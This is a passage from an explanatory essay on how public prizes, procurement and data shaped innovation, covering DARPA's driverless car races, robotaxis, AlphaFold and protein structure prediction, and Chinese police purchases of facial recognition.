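Before both desert races, DARPA told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could handle the terrain. Stanford's team therefore used a standard Volkswagen and concentrated on software. A group led by Volkswagen researchers adapted the vehicle for computer control. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes how the vehicle worked.

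Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team the route as a list of 2,935 points, each with a speed limit and a permitted width. With the route already planned, Stanley had to determine its position and find drivable ground inside a corridor that was sometimes only three metres wide.

Stanley estimated its position 100 times a second by combining data from satellite navigation, motion sensors and wheel speed. It used a Kalman filter, a standard method that gives more weight to measurements expected to be more accurate. Each sensor made up for weaknesses in the others. In one test on a paved road, after Stanley had driven 1.3 km without a satellite signal, its estimated position was off by only 1.7 metres.

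To find obstacles, five lasers on the roof measured the height of the ground ahead. The simplest rule is to report an obstacle wherever two nearby points differ in height by more than, say, 15 cm. But a vehicle on a rough track is constantly pitching and rolling, and the software never knows its tilt exactly. An error of half a degree moves a point 30 metres away up or down by

30 m × tan 0.5° ≈ 0.26 m

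which is enough to create an imaginary 26 cm wall on a flat road. On Stanford's test data, the simple rule marked 12.6 per cent of drivable ground as blocked. Equipment that measured tilt accurately enough to prevent this would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The team found a cheaper solution when it noticed that the false walls usually came from comparing measurements taken at different times. If two lasers measure neighbouring points almost simultaneously, the same tilt error affects both and largely cancels out. If a second passes between them, the vehicle may have pitched in the meantime. Stanley therefore reported an obstacle only if

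P(|z₁ − z₂| > δ) > α

where z₁ and z₂ are the two heights, δ is the smallest step that counts as an obstacle, and α is the confidence required. The program assumed that the uncertainty in the height difference grew with the time between the two measurements, so it needed a bigger apparent step to reach the same confidence.

Stanford had the program learn the values of δ, α and several other parameters. A person drove the car, avoiding obstacles, while the software labelled the ground under the wheels as drivable and a strip on either side as blocked. The software then adjusted one parameter at a time and kept each change that made its map agree better with the labels. On new data, the proportion of drivable ground marked as blocked fell from 12.6 per cent to 0.002 per cent. The proportion of roadside ground marked as blocked barely changed, from 22.6 to 22.0 per cent, so the tuning had not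 just made the program report fewer obstacles everywhere.

Lasers alone were too short-sighted for the race. They detected obstacles up to about 22 metres away, which was safe up to 25 mph, and the team thought it needed 35 mph to finish in time. A camera could cover 70 metres or more, but the colour of a desert road changes with the light, the dust and the surface. Stanley used the lasers to keep retraining the camera's software:

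1. The lasers identified a patch of safe ground 10 to 20 metres ahead.
2. The software found the same patch in the camera image and recorded its colours.
3. It marked ground further away as drivable if the colours matched and the area connected to the safe patch.
4. It repeated this with each new image, gradually forgetting colours that no longer appeared.

When Stanley drove from pavement onto grass, its software adapted to the new surface in less than a second. The team knew that ground can change colour and still be safe to drive on, as it often is, so they did not use the camera for steering. If the camera did not detect a clear path at least 40 metres ahead, the car slowed to 25 mph and relied on its lasers. The Autonomous Land Vehicle's software, by contrast, had searched the camera image for road edges and misidentified shadows as edges.

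### Whether the prizes caused the progress

DARPA thought the competition had produced the improvement. In 2004 it doubted there would be much progress without either the race or substantial new investment. DARPA (2014) quoted one of its officers calling the first race the "spark" for later advances. DARPA was judging its own contest, so it is not the best source, though it has some good evidence for its view.

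Of the 195 applicants in 2005, 160 were new, and Stanford had formed its team only in July 2004, after the first race. Another entrant, Team DAD, led by the brothers David and Bruce Hall, invented a spinning sensor with 64 lasers that measured distances in every direction. The team's vehicle covered only 26 miles in 2005, but the brothers' loudspeaker company, Velodyne, began selling the sensor, and most of the vehicles that finished in 2007 carried one.

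However, many of Stanley's methods were older than the prize. Thrun and colleagues acknowledge that Dean Pomerleau had trained a program on human driving more than a decade earlier. In 1995, he and a colleague at Carnegie Mellon crossed the United States in a car that steered itself almost all the way while they worked the pedals. Stanley also used ordinary computers, carrying six with laptop processors and needing only three to drive. Someone might have combined these methods and computers by 2007 or 2008 without a prize, but we can't observe what would have happened if DARPA had spent the money on contracts instead.

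Prizes for English farm machinery provide a better test of whether prizes encourage invention than DARPA's races do. The economists Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied a century of these prizes, which the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered from 1839. The prizes attracted many more competitors and raised the quality of patents in the same fields. A prize can look effective because its organisers chose a field that was already advancing, but the society chose some of its categories by a fixed rotation, and the effect on patents was particularly clear in those. DARPA chose its field deliberately, so the progress that followed its races could partly reflect advances already under way.

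The same study found that medals mattered more than cash, which fits the races. DARPA spent $7.8 million to run the 2005 event, plus the $2 million prize. More than 1,000 people worked on the 43 teams that reached the qualifying round. If each person gave three months, worth perhaps $20,000, their labour would have been worth about $20 million, ten times the prize. They worked for publicity or out of interest, and perhaps for a job afterwards.

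Even if the prizes had only shown what was already possible, they would have affected investors. A company considering a driverless car in early 2004 had little reason to think that p in the investment condition was more than tiny. After October 2005, it could point to five vehicles that had crossed a desert.

### The Army's missed target and Google's recruits

DARPA displayed the five finishers at the Pentagon and expected their technology to reach military vehicles. Oshkosh, which had built TerraMax, adapted its system to an Army supply truck and demonstrated it in January 2006. DARPA also had hopes for Future Combat Systems, the Army's plan for a new family of crewed and robotic vehicles, but the Defense Department cancelled that programme in 2009.

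The 2015 deadline passed with the goal unmet. By then the Army had bought thousands of small remote-controlled robots for jobs such as bomb disposal, but its fighting vehicles all had crews. *The Army's Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle (AMPV)* (Congressional Research Service, 2016) estimates that the Army was still using about 3,000 vehicles from the M-113 family of armoured carriers, which dates from the 1960s, for tasks such as moving the wounded. The Army planned to replace them with another crewed vehicle based on an existing design.

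Private companies made more use of the races. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team, writes in a note published with Brachman, Gunning and Burke's *DARPA's Impact on AI* (2020) that Google's co-founder Larry Page was in the crowd in 2005 and a few years later persuaded him to start the company's self-driving car project, now called Waymo. Most of the early team had taken part in the races, including Chris Urmson, who had directed the team that built Boss. Another of Boss's engineers, Bryan Salesky, later co-founded Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen funded.

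Thrun, who benefited from DARPA's races as much as anyone, believes self-driving cars would not exist without the agency. It would be easier to defend the weaker claim that they would have arrived later. But the movement of people from the races to the companies is well documented. The government had paid to assemble a group of specialists for a military purpose, and Google hired from that group to build self-driving cars for civilians.

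### Forecasts, spending and closures

Companies predicted driverless services well before they could provide them:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2012: Google's Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to be using driverless cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, in suburbs of Phoenix |
| August 2016: Ford planned a driverless car for ride-hailing in 2021 | Argo AI, its partner, closed in October 2022 |
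| November 2017: General Motors (GM) planned driverless taxis in large cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened a limited service in San Francisco in 2022, and GM stopped funding it in December 2024 |
| April 2019: Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025 |

Many of the companies' engineers had seen their vehicles go from driving 7 miles to driving 132 in 19 months, and may have expected progress to continue at that rate. But a taxi has to handle rare events over millions of miles, while a vehicle in a desert race only has to succeed once. As engineers fix a taxi's problems, the ones that remain are rarer and take longer to find.

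Ford announced a $1 billion investment in Argo in 2017, and Volkswagen followed with $2.6 billion in cash and assets. When Argo failed to attract new investors, the two companies closed it and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford decided that systems to assist human drivers would pay off sooner.

Cruise ended after a single accident and its aftermath. In October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits, saying among its reasons that the company had misrepresented safety information. GM gave up on Cruise 14 months later, after spending more than $10 billion, about a thousand times what DARPA had spent on the 2005 race. Waymo, backed by Google's parent company Alphabet, survived and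 raised $5.6 billion in 2024 and another $16 billion in February 2026.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo is by far the largest American operator. It operated in 14 cities in September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* (UA.News), citing TechCrunch, reports that Waymo sold about 50,000 rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 a week by early 2026, and that it now has 15 markets. In California, Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

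Its competitors are much smaller. Amazon's Zoox, whose vehicles have no steering wheel, had carried 1 million riders in San Francisco and Las Vegas by November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). Tesla had more than 1,500 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas that month, up from 42 in May, as Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports.

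El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) summarises Waymo's published safety figures. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five cities with nobody at the wheel. They had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, they had about 180 such crashes; at the human rate, they would have had about 1,020. Waymo also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

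The company chose the comparison itself, but the difference is too large for a modest bias to explain. The distance is too short for a reliable comparison of deaths alone. Americans die on the roads at about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause only about three deaths over the same distance. Most of the miles were also on city streets, since Waymo opened motorway rides to the public only in November 2025.

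Waymo had trouble on motorways a year later. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get round police vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic. The DMV banned Waymo's cars from California's motorways, and the company suspended motorway rides in every market. *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a report in the Bulgarian newspaper СЕГА, quotes the DMV's explanation that the cars had repeatedly entered active work zones and were an immediate danger to the public. In May, Waymo had recalled vehicles after floodwater swept one off a road in San Antonio. These failures resemble the brittleness of expert systems, because a car with an excellent average record can do something that hardly any human driver would.

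It is also unclear whether the service makes money. Alphabet does not publish separate profits for Waymo, and the group of businesses that includes it lost $4.4 billion in 2024. Hubbard reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger. If half of a car's miles are empty, the fare for each paid mile has to cover the cost of driving two. Human taxi drivers also travel empty between customers, but they usually bear that cost themselves.

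### Why driverless cars arrived when they did

People were as willing to pay for driving in 1985 as in 2005. Taxi passengers were already paying drivers, and armies would have preferred to send supplies without risking a driver. Demand hardly changed, so it cannot explain why driverless taxis appeared around 2020 and not 20 years earlier.

Technology-push explains the timing better. By 2005, satellite navigation, affordable lasers, fast small computers and programs that could learn what a road looked like were all available, and the desert race needed little more. City driving also required reliable recognition of pedestrians and cyclists, which improved rapidly after 2012, when researchers began training much larger neural networks on images. Companies invested after technical successes. Google started its project two years after the Urban Challenge, and Ford and GM invested heavily from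 2016, when the technology looked close to ready.

Nor did they invest because a simpler method had failed. Human drivers already worked well, so B was high. A robotaxi company has to offer a ride that is cheaper, safer or more pleasant than one that customers can already buy. Some evidence from Los Angeles suggests that Waymo is doing so. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that ride-hailing drivers there had worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. Other changes in the market may have contributed.

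The one strong piece of evidence for demand-pull is that DARPA, in both of its reports, gave Congress's goal as a reason for choosing ground vehicles for its first prize. A stated reason is stronger evidence than the order of events. Without the 2001 act, DARPA might have offered its prize for something else, and Page would have had no race to watch. But Congress wanted combat vehicles, and its goal did not lead the Army to buy them once the races had shown that the technology was promising.

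Demand also helps explain where the companies went next. Kara Kockelman, a civil engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told Texas Public Radio that Waymo and Tesla started in Austin because Texas had permissive rules and the city liked new technology. Mild weather may have helped, since rain and flooding cause problems for the cars. The companies then expanded to the state's other large cities, and Kockelman thought they chose these simply because large populations take a lot of rides.

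## Protein structure prediction and the machines built for it

Driverless cars had to beat human drivers, who already did the job well. Biologists also had a working method for finding a protein's shape, but it was far too slow for the number of proteins they knew about. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, often several hundred, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does in the body and which drugs can attach to it.

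Around 2000, IBM, the US government and a hedge-fund billionaire each began spending heavily on the problem. AlphaFold 2, which solved much of it, came from a different organisation in 2020.

### Why structures were scarce

Researchers usually determine a protein's structure by purifying the protein, finding conditions in which it will crystallise, and working out where its atoms are from the way the crystal scatters X-rays. One structure can take months or years, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). Laboratories had found the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, while DNA sequencing had revealed the amino-acid sequences of billions. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that even for human proteins, laboratory structures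 covered only 17 per cent of the amino acids.

Biologists therefore hoped to calculate the shape from the sequence. They could not test every possible shape, because there were far too many. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a moderate-sized protein might have 10³⁰⁰. That left two approaches. One was to simulate the forces between the atoms and watch the chain fold. The other was to look for a related protein whose structure was already known, because related proteins keep much the same shape even when their sequences differ greatly.

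### The CASP contest

Since 1994, researchers have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction). The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just found or will soon find, but have not published. Contestants get only the sequences and typically have three weeks to return their predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Like DARPA's desert races, CASP is a public test open to outsiders, but it doesn't offer a large cash prize.

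The main score is GDT-TS, which runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their real positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. The score is the average of the four percentages. If 40 per cent of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 60 per cent within 2, 80 per cent within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 70. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, a score of about 20 indicates a largely random model. Researchers generally treat a score above 90 as comparable to a laboratory result.

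Contestants improved steadily on proteins with known relatives as tools for finding distant relatives got better, but they made little progress on proteins without known relatives. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, difficult proteins remained intractable from the mid-1990s until 2016. In the hardest category, the best group's median score was around 40 or lower in every contest from 2006 to 2016. The proteins were different each time, so these scores are only a rough measure of progress, but no group came close to 90.

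### Two machines for simulating folding

In December 1999, IBM announced Blue Gene, a five-year, $100 million project to build a computer that could perform a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations a second. Peterson (1999), in *Simplicity makes for superfast computing*, put this at 500 times the speed of any existing computer. The $100 million was IBM's initial commitment, so the final cost may have differed.

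A rough calculation shows why such speed seemed necessary. Suppose a protein takes a tenth of a millisecond to fold and each step of the simulation covers a millionth of a billionth of a second, so the simulation needs 10¹¹ steps. The protein and the water around it might contain 30,000 atoms, so comparing every atom with every other takes about 10⁹ force calculations per step. At 1,000 operations for each calculation, the total is 10²³ operations, or about three years' work for the computer IBM was planning. Real programs use shortcuts to reduce this total, but the job was still enormous.

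IBM wanted to use the machine to understand how proteins fold, a more ambitious goal than predicting their final shape. *IBM gears up to gene challenge* (Crease, 2003) reports that the company called folding a "grand challenge". The project looks more like technology-push than demand-pull, because IBM was itself paying for the research, made its money selling computers, and had chosen a problem that would show off a new design.

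The first version, Blue Gene/L, became the world's fastest computer in 2004. IBM built it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, according to the company's own history. Livermore works mainly on nuclear weapons. By 2005 its machine had a peak speed of about 360 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of the original target. Datamation reported that a research centre in Tokyo had signed a contract to use a Blue Gene/L for work on protein structures. But the Blue Gene machines did not give biologists a general way to predict structures, and CASP scores on hard proteins stayed low.

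David Shaw, the founder of a successful hedge fund, paid for a more specialised computer. Engineers at his private laboratory, D. E. Shaw Research, designed chips that calculated the forces between atoms in hardware. In 2007 they predicted that the machine, Anton, would be able to simulate a millisecond of a protein's motion, and within three years it had. In 2011 the laboratory's scientists described simulations in which 12 small proteins folded by themselves into nearly the right shapes.

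Anton came closer to its designers' predictions than any other machine built to simulate folding. Its results were also good evidence that the physics in the simulations was roughly right. But the largest of the 12 proteins it simulated had only 80 amino acids, and the method was far too slow to use on millions of proteins. The laboratory has not published what the machines cost.

### Structures from an assembly line

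The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tried to speed up the laboratory work instead. In 2000 it launched the Protein Structure Initiative, which aimed to make the structures of most proteins easy to obtain from their DNA sequences, according to *The JCSG high-throughput structural biology pipeline*. Laboratories would use automated equipment to determine the structures of selected proteins, and computers would model related proteins.

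This was close to demand-pull, since a public agency with a budget was responding to a method that could not keep up. But *The JCSG high-throughput structural biology pipeline* also credits the success of automated DNA sequencing, which had made people think they could automate the study of structures too. *1,000 structures and more from the MCSG* describes much early optimism that the effort could cover every kind of protein.

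In its first five years, the initiative spent about $270 million and produced more than 1,100 structures, or roughly $245,000 for each, though much of the money went on developing equipment and methods. By the end of the second phase in 2010, the total had passed 4,800. *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank* classes 85 per cent of these as unique, meaning they had little resemblance to any protein with a known structure. Even so, most proteins still had no known structure.

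Japan had a similar project, Protein 3000, which promised 3,000 structures in five years and produced 3,199. According to *The evolution of structural genomics*, they represented 1,192 new protein families, compared with 597 for the American initiative by the same measure. Protein 3000 was also the most expensive life-science project the Japanese government had ever funded, and critics complained in the scientific press about how the money was distributed. The structures had little immediate impact, partly because nobody knew what many of the proteins did. Ten years later, however, a machine-learning program needed just such a large and varied collection of structures.

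### How AlphaFold 2 works

DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, began working on protein structures in 2016, soon after its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. Its first AlphaFold won the 2018 contest. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives its total score on the hardest proteins as 52.8, against 36.6 for the next group. Each total is the sum, over all the proteins, of how far the group scored above the average entry. DeepMind replaced the program with a completely different one for the 2020 contest.

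AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for related sequences from other organisms and arranges them in a table, with one row for each protein and one column for each position in the chain. Suppose the amino acid at position 20 has a positive charge and touches a negatively charged one at position 75. If a mutation makes position 20 negative, the two will repel each other and the protein may stop working, unless position 75 changes as well. So when two columns tend to change together across many species, the two positions are probably close together in the folded protein. Researchers had used this clue before, but AlphaFold 2 learned from examples how to interpret it.

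The program also keeps a second table, the pair representation, with a set of numbers for every pair of amino acids that describes how they relate to each other. A neural network of 48 layers, or blocks, repeatedly updates each table using the other. The entries for different pairs have to be consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A cannot be more than 11 from C. One of the update rules therefore works on triangles. In simplified form, it is

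z_ij ← z_ij + Σ_k a(z_ik)·b(z_jk)

where z_ij is the entry for amino acids i and j, k stands for each possible third amino acid, and a and b are functions that the network learns in training. The rule combines what the table already contains about i and k with what it contains about j and k, which lets the network learn to correct distances that could not exist together. It is expensive, because a chain of N amino acids has N² pairs and each pair needs N comparisons. Doubling the length of the chain multiplies this work by eight.

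Next, a part of the network called the structure module converts the tables into a shape. It begins with all the amino acids at a single point, then moves and rotates each one separately. The chain may break temporarily while this happens, so the program can correct one part without moving the rest.

Finally, the program feeds its results back into the network and runs it again, which DeepMind calls recycling. Jumper and colleagues examined the network after each block and found that it settled on the structure of one protein almost at once, but rearranged its predicted structure for a difficult protein from the COVID-19 virus many times. The program also estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is.

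DeepMind trained the network on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which laboratories have contributed structures since 1971. It then used the network to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, and trained a new copy on the laboratory structures and the predictions with the highest confidence scores.

In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Its median score in the hardest category was 87, up from nearly 60 for the first AlphaFold. It was much less accurate when it could find fewer than about 30 related sequences, or when a protein got its shape mainly from contact with other proteins.

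IBM had been counting on physical simulation, but AlphaFold 2 uses it only at the very end, to remove small impossibilities such as overlapping atoms. Jumper and colleagues found that this step did not make the structures more accurate. AlphaFold 2 also does not explain how a protein gets from a loose chain to its final shape, which IBM had set out to learn. The planners of the Protein Structure Initiative came closer to anticipating the successful method. They had expected laboratories to supply a varied set of structures and computers to predict the rest, though they thought the computers would mostly copy the structures of closely related proteins.

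### What AlphaFold 2 cost

Each AlphaFold 2 model trained on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3, a chip designed for neural networks, for about 11 days. Google rented out eight such cores for about $8 an hour at the time, so the bill for one model would have been

16 × $8 × 264 hours ≈ $34,000

DeepMind used five models in the contest and needed an earlier one to produce the extra training examples. Even if all six required a full run, the total would be about $200,000, or 0.2 per cent of the sum IBM announced for Blue Gene. This excludes failed experiments and several years of salaries, which probably cost far more.

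AlphaFold 2 required a large amount of arithmetic. Its 128 TPU cores had a combined peak speed of roughly 7 quadrillion operations a second, about 20 times that of Blue Gene/L in 2005. Blue Gene/L would have needed around seven months to match one 11-day run, though this comparison somewhat overstates the TPUs' advantage because their arithmetic is less precise. IBM's planners were right that the problem would take a great deal of computing, but they could not have known that someone would use that computing to learn from examples, or that it would cost so little by 2020.

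The examples were the expensive part. At $100,000 per laboratory structure, well below the average for the Protein Structure Initiative's first phase, 100,000 structures would cost $10 billion. Governments paid for much of this over several decades, usually because a biologist wanted to study a particular protein. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) likewise describes AlphaFold as built on decades of laboratory work. The 4,800 structures from the initiative's first two phases were a small part of the archive, but they were probably more useful for training, on average, than the others, because NIH's laboratories had deliberately chosen unfamiliar proteins.

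AlphaFold 2 was therefore cheap to train, but it depended on one of the most expensive data sets in science. Comparing only the computers makes it look as though DeepMind succeeded with a fraction of IBM's budget, because it omits the cost of the data. In terms of the investment condition, the public archive had greatly reduced C for anyone who wanted to try machine learning, and recent advances in neural networks had raised p. Demand for structures had been just as strong in 1999, so DeepMind's decision looks more like technology-push, although the need for structures made the problem worth choosing.

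### How much progress came from faster computers

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to measure the contribution of computing in several fields, including chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. They collected records of programs' performance and the computing power each had used, fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power, and calculated how much of the variation in performance the line explained.

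Any two things that grow over time will appear related on this test, even if neither affects the other. In an appendix, Thompson and colleagues therefore repeated the test using changes from one observation to the next. The table shows both results.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained | Variation explained, using changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 3% |
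| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 24% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3–7 days ahead | Error smaller by 0.30–0.36 °F | 73–94% | 0.4–37% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 GDT-TS points | 87% | 95% |

Thompson and colleagues point out that the second test is severe, because it counts only immediate benefits and programmers may take years to make full use of a new computer. They rely more on engineering experience. Weather forecasters, for example, run a model for longer to check whether it improves before they buy a faster machine. Such experience is good evidence that computing helps, but it doesn't establish that computing caused 88 per cent of the progress in chess. Thompson and colleagues also mention an estimate that a modern chess program could have played at world-champion level on an ordinary 1994 personal computer.

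For proteins, the figures are weaker still. The researchers went through about 200 papers and found usable data on computing for only five programs, two of which were versions of AlphaFold. The 95 per cent in the last column is therefore based on only four changes from one program to the next. AlphaFold 2 also differed from earlier programs in its design and training data, so the 6.7 points cannot be due to computing alone.

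Another of their tests separates the two better. The group behind Rosetta@home, which runs folding software on volunteers' computers, gave the same method more computing power. For each tenfold increase in computing power, the fitted gain on the hardest proteins was 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.3 GDT-TS points. (The paper's text gives 3 per cent, which does not match its table.) Faster computers made AlphaFold 2 possible, but at that rate the method it replaced would have needed 100 tenfold increases to gain 30 points, far more computing power than anyone will ever have.

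### Simpler programs and their dependence on AlphaFold

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, extended AlphaFold's method to DNA, drugs and other molecules, and researchers have since found that they can leave out parts of its design. *Protenix-Mini+* (2025) cuts the 48 blocks in the main part to 16 with little loss of accuracy. Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues (2025), in *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations*, removed one of the design's two operations on triangles and matched AlphaFold 3's accuracy with 34 per cent less training. Accuracy fell when they removed the pair updates entirely and left an ordinary transformer.

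Apple's researchers were more successful with an ordinary transformer. *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) dropped both the table of related sequences and the pair representation. On a fairly easy set of proteins, its largest model achieved over 95 per cent of AlphaFold 2's performance on most measures. On proteins from the 2020 contest, that model's average GDT-TS was 64, compared with 78 for AlphaFold 2.

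However, they trained that model on about 9 million structures, nearly all of them predicted by AlphaFold 2 and another program. It also relies on a separate language model already trained on protein sequences. The design is simpler, but it depended on more complicated programs for its training data, so a simple method that works in 2025 would not necessarily have worked in 2018.

Other groups are making their systems bigger. *SeedFold* (2025) reports that widening the network improves accuracy more than adding layers. Its model also trains on data derived from AlphaFold 2. At the 2026 CASP contest in Rome, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that the team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and chooses the best result, and that the team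 tuned it on one of China's fastest supercomputers. General-purpose AI agents can also predict structures reasonably well with access to the databases, but *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found that they did much worse without them.

### What drug developers have gained

Drug companies had an obvious use for protein structures, since most drugs work by attaching to a protein, but they started paying for AlphaFold-like programs mainly after DeepMind showed that the method worked. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* describes how they came to support OpenFold, an academic project founded in 2021 to build a free equivalent. They did not want to depend on Google, which restricts the use of AlphaFold 3 and whose parent company has its own drug-discovery business, Isomorphic Labs.

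Researchers now routinely use predicted structures, for example to interpret X-ray and microscope data. They can usually look up a protein's approximate shape instead of spending months on an experiment to get a first idea of it. In 2026 DeepMind and its partners added almost 2 million predicted structures of protein complexes (proteins joined together) to a free database, according to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*.

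Predicting how a protein binds to a potential drug is harder. Inc. Russia reports a test in which the latest OpenFold program was highly accurate for only about a third of 1,056 protein-drug combinations. Five drug companies then trained the program on 20,167 of their confidential structures, without showing them to one another, and the proportion rose to over half. The public archive has more than 200,000 structures, but perhaps only 10,000 show a protein with a drug-like molecule attached. The shortage of laboratory data is again the reverse salient. The result has not been peer reviewed, and outside researchers cannot yet test the improved program.

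Some programs also design new proteins that could serve as drugs. Biohub (2026), the research organisation that developed ESMFold2, says its researchers used the program to design proteins that attach to five targets important in cancer and immunology. It says the computer search took days and laboratory tests confirmed that the proteins attached tightly. The tests did not involve patients. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, mostly because they do too little good or too much harm, and researchers cannot tell from a protein's shape whether blocking it will treat a disease.

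## Facial recognition bought by the Chinese state

Like AlphaFold 2, many Chinese facial recognition companies depended on data that governments had paid for. Chinese police forces bought a great deal of facial recognition software in the 2010s. A company that won a contract received money and often access to police video as well.

The large programmes of the 1950s to the 2000s each happened once, so nobody can be certain what would have happened without the money. But only some of China's thousands of facial recognition companies won police contracts, so economists can compare the winners with the rest.

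### Counting contracts and software

Two studies make this comparison. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) examines whether police data helps companies develop products for other customers. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether political unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition, and how those purchases affect unrest and the companies. In a conference commentary also titled *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, Bombardini (2021) described the two studies as the first to show that government purchases of AI software have important effects on commercial AI. The two studies share authors and most of their data, so neither independently confirms the other.

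The researchers identified 7,837 facial recognition companies from business databases. They then searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which a police force or other security agency bought from one of these companies. Only 1,095 of the companies, or 14 per cent, won such a contract. In one contract from August 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

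To measure invention, the researchers counted new software and major upgrades, which Chinese companies have to register with a government ministry. As a check, they looked up the 103 releases that Megvii, a large facial recognition company, had listed in its share prospectus, and found all of them in the register.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman labelled 13,000 programs by hand by intended customer and trained a neural network to label the rest. A system for recognising shoppers counted as commercial, and one for monitoring a city's traffic counted as government software. The network's labels matched the human ones only 72 per cent of the time. Its mistakes probably lower the commercial totals, because it tended to put doubtful cases in a third category for general software. The results hardly changed when they counted only programs that the network classified with higher confidence.

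### Police purchases after unrest

*AI-tocracy* uses 9,267 news reports of protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. When a prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city) had about 18 more of these events than usual in a quarter, its police signed roughly 0.7 more facial recognition contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest.

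Something else might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. A fast-growing city, for instance, may have more protests and also more money for software. The researchers therefore used the weather to predict unrest, because a thunderstorm can affect whether a protest takes place but gives the police no other obvious reason to buy facial recognition. Their predictions for each prefecture used 18 weather measurements and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Unrest predicted this way had an even larger effect on purchases.

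This is the clearest shift in demand in any of the cases, and it nearly meets Mowery and Rosenberg's strict test. But the contracts do not state a political motive, and the researchers inferred one from the timing.

The software also seems to have reduced unrest, as the police wanted. Weather that usually brings people onto the streets had about a quarter less effect on unrest in prefectures whose police had bought substantially more facial recognition. Where they had also bought many cameras, the effect fell by about half. Neither facial recognition bought by schools, hospitals and banks nor cameras without facial recognition made a clear difference. Cameras alone were a simpler method that had not worked well enough, but there is no record that the police bought the software for that reason.

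### What the contracts did for the companies

Beraja and colleagues then followed companies for two years after their first police contract, counting only contracts that came after a quarter of above-average unrest.

| Comparison | Extra programs of all kinds | Extra commercial programs |
|---|---|---|
| Police contract or no contract | 10.7 | 5.1 |
| Police contract or another government contract | 9.8 | 5.5 |
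| Police contract or another government contract, adjusted for company size and contract value | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Before winning their contracts, these companies had not released software any faster than the others. But a company that can win a contract at a politically sensitive time may have good connections, which could help it in other ways. So the researchers also compared police contracts with contracts from bodies such as state hospitals and schools in places with similar unrest. The difference was still 9.8 programs.

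The adjusted figures are less convincing, because neither the difference of 4.0 programs nor the difference of 2.0 for commercial software can be statistically distinguished from zero. Beraja and colleagues consider the adjustment too strict, because a valuable contract is one way a purchase helps a company. That is a fair defence of their claim that purchases matter, but it leaves open whether police contracts are special or just larger. When they used the weather to predict unrest, the adjusted difference was 4.1 programs and statistically stronger.

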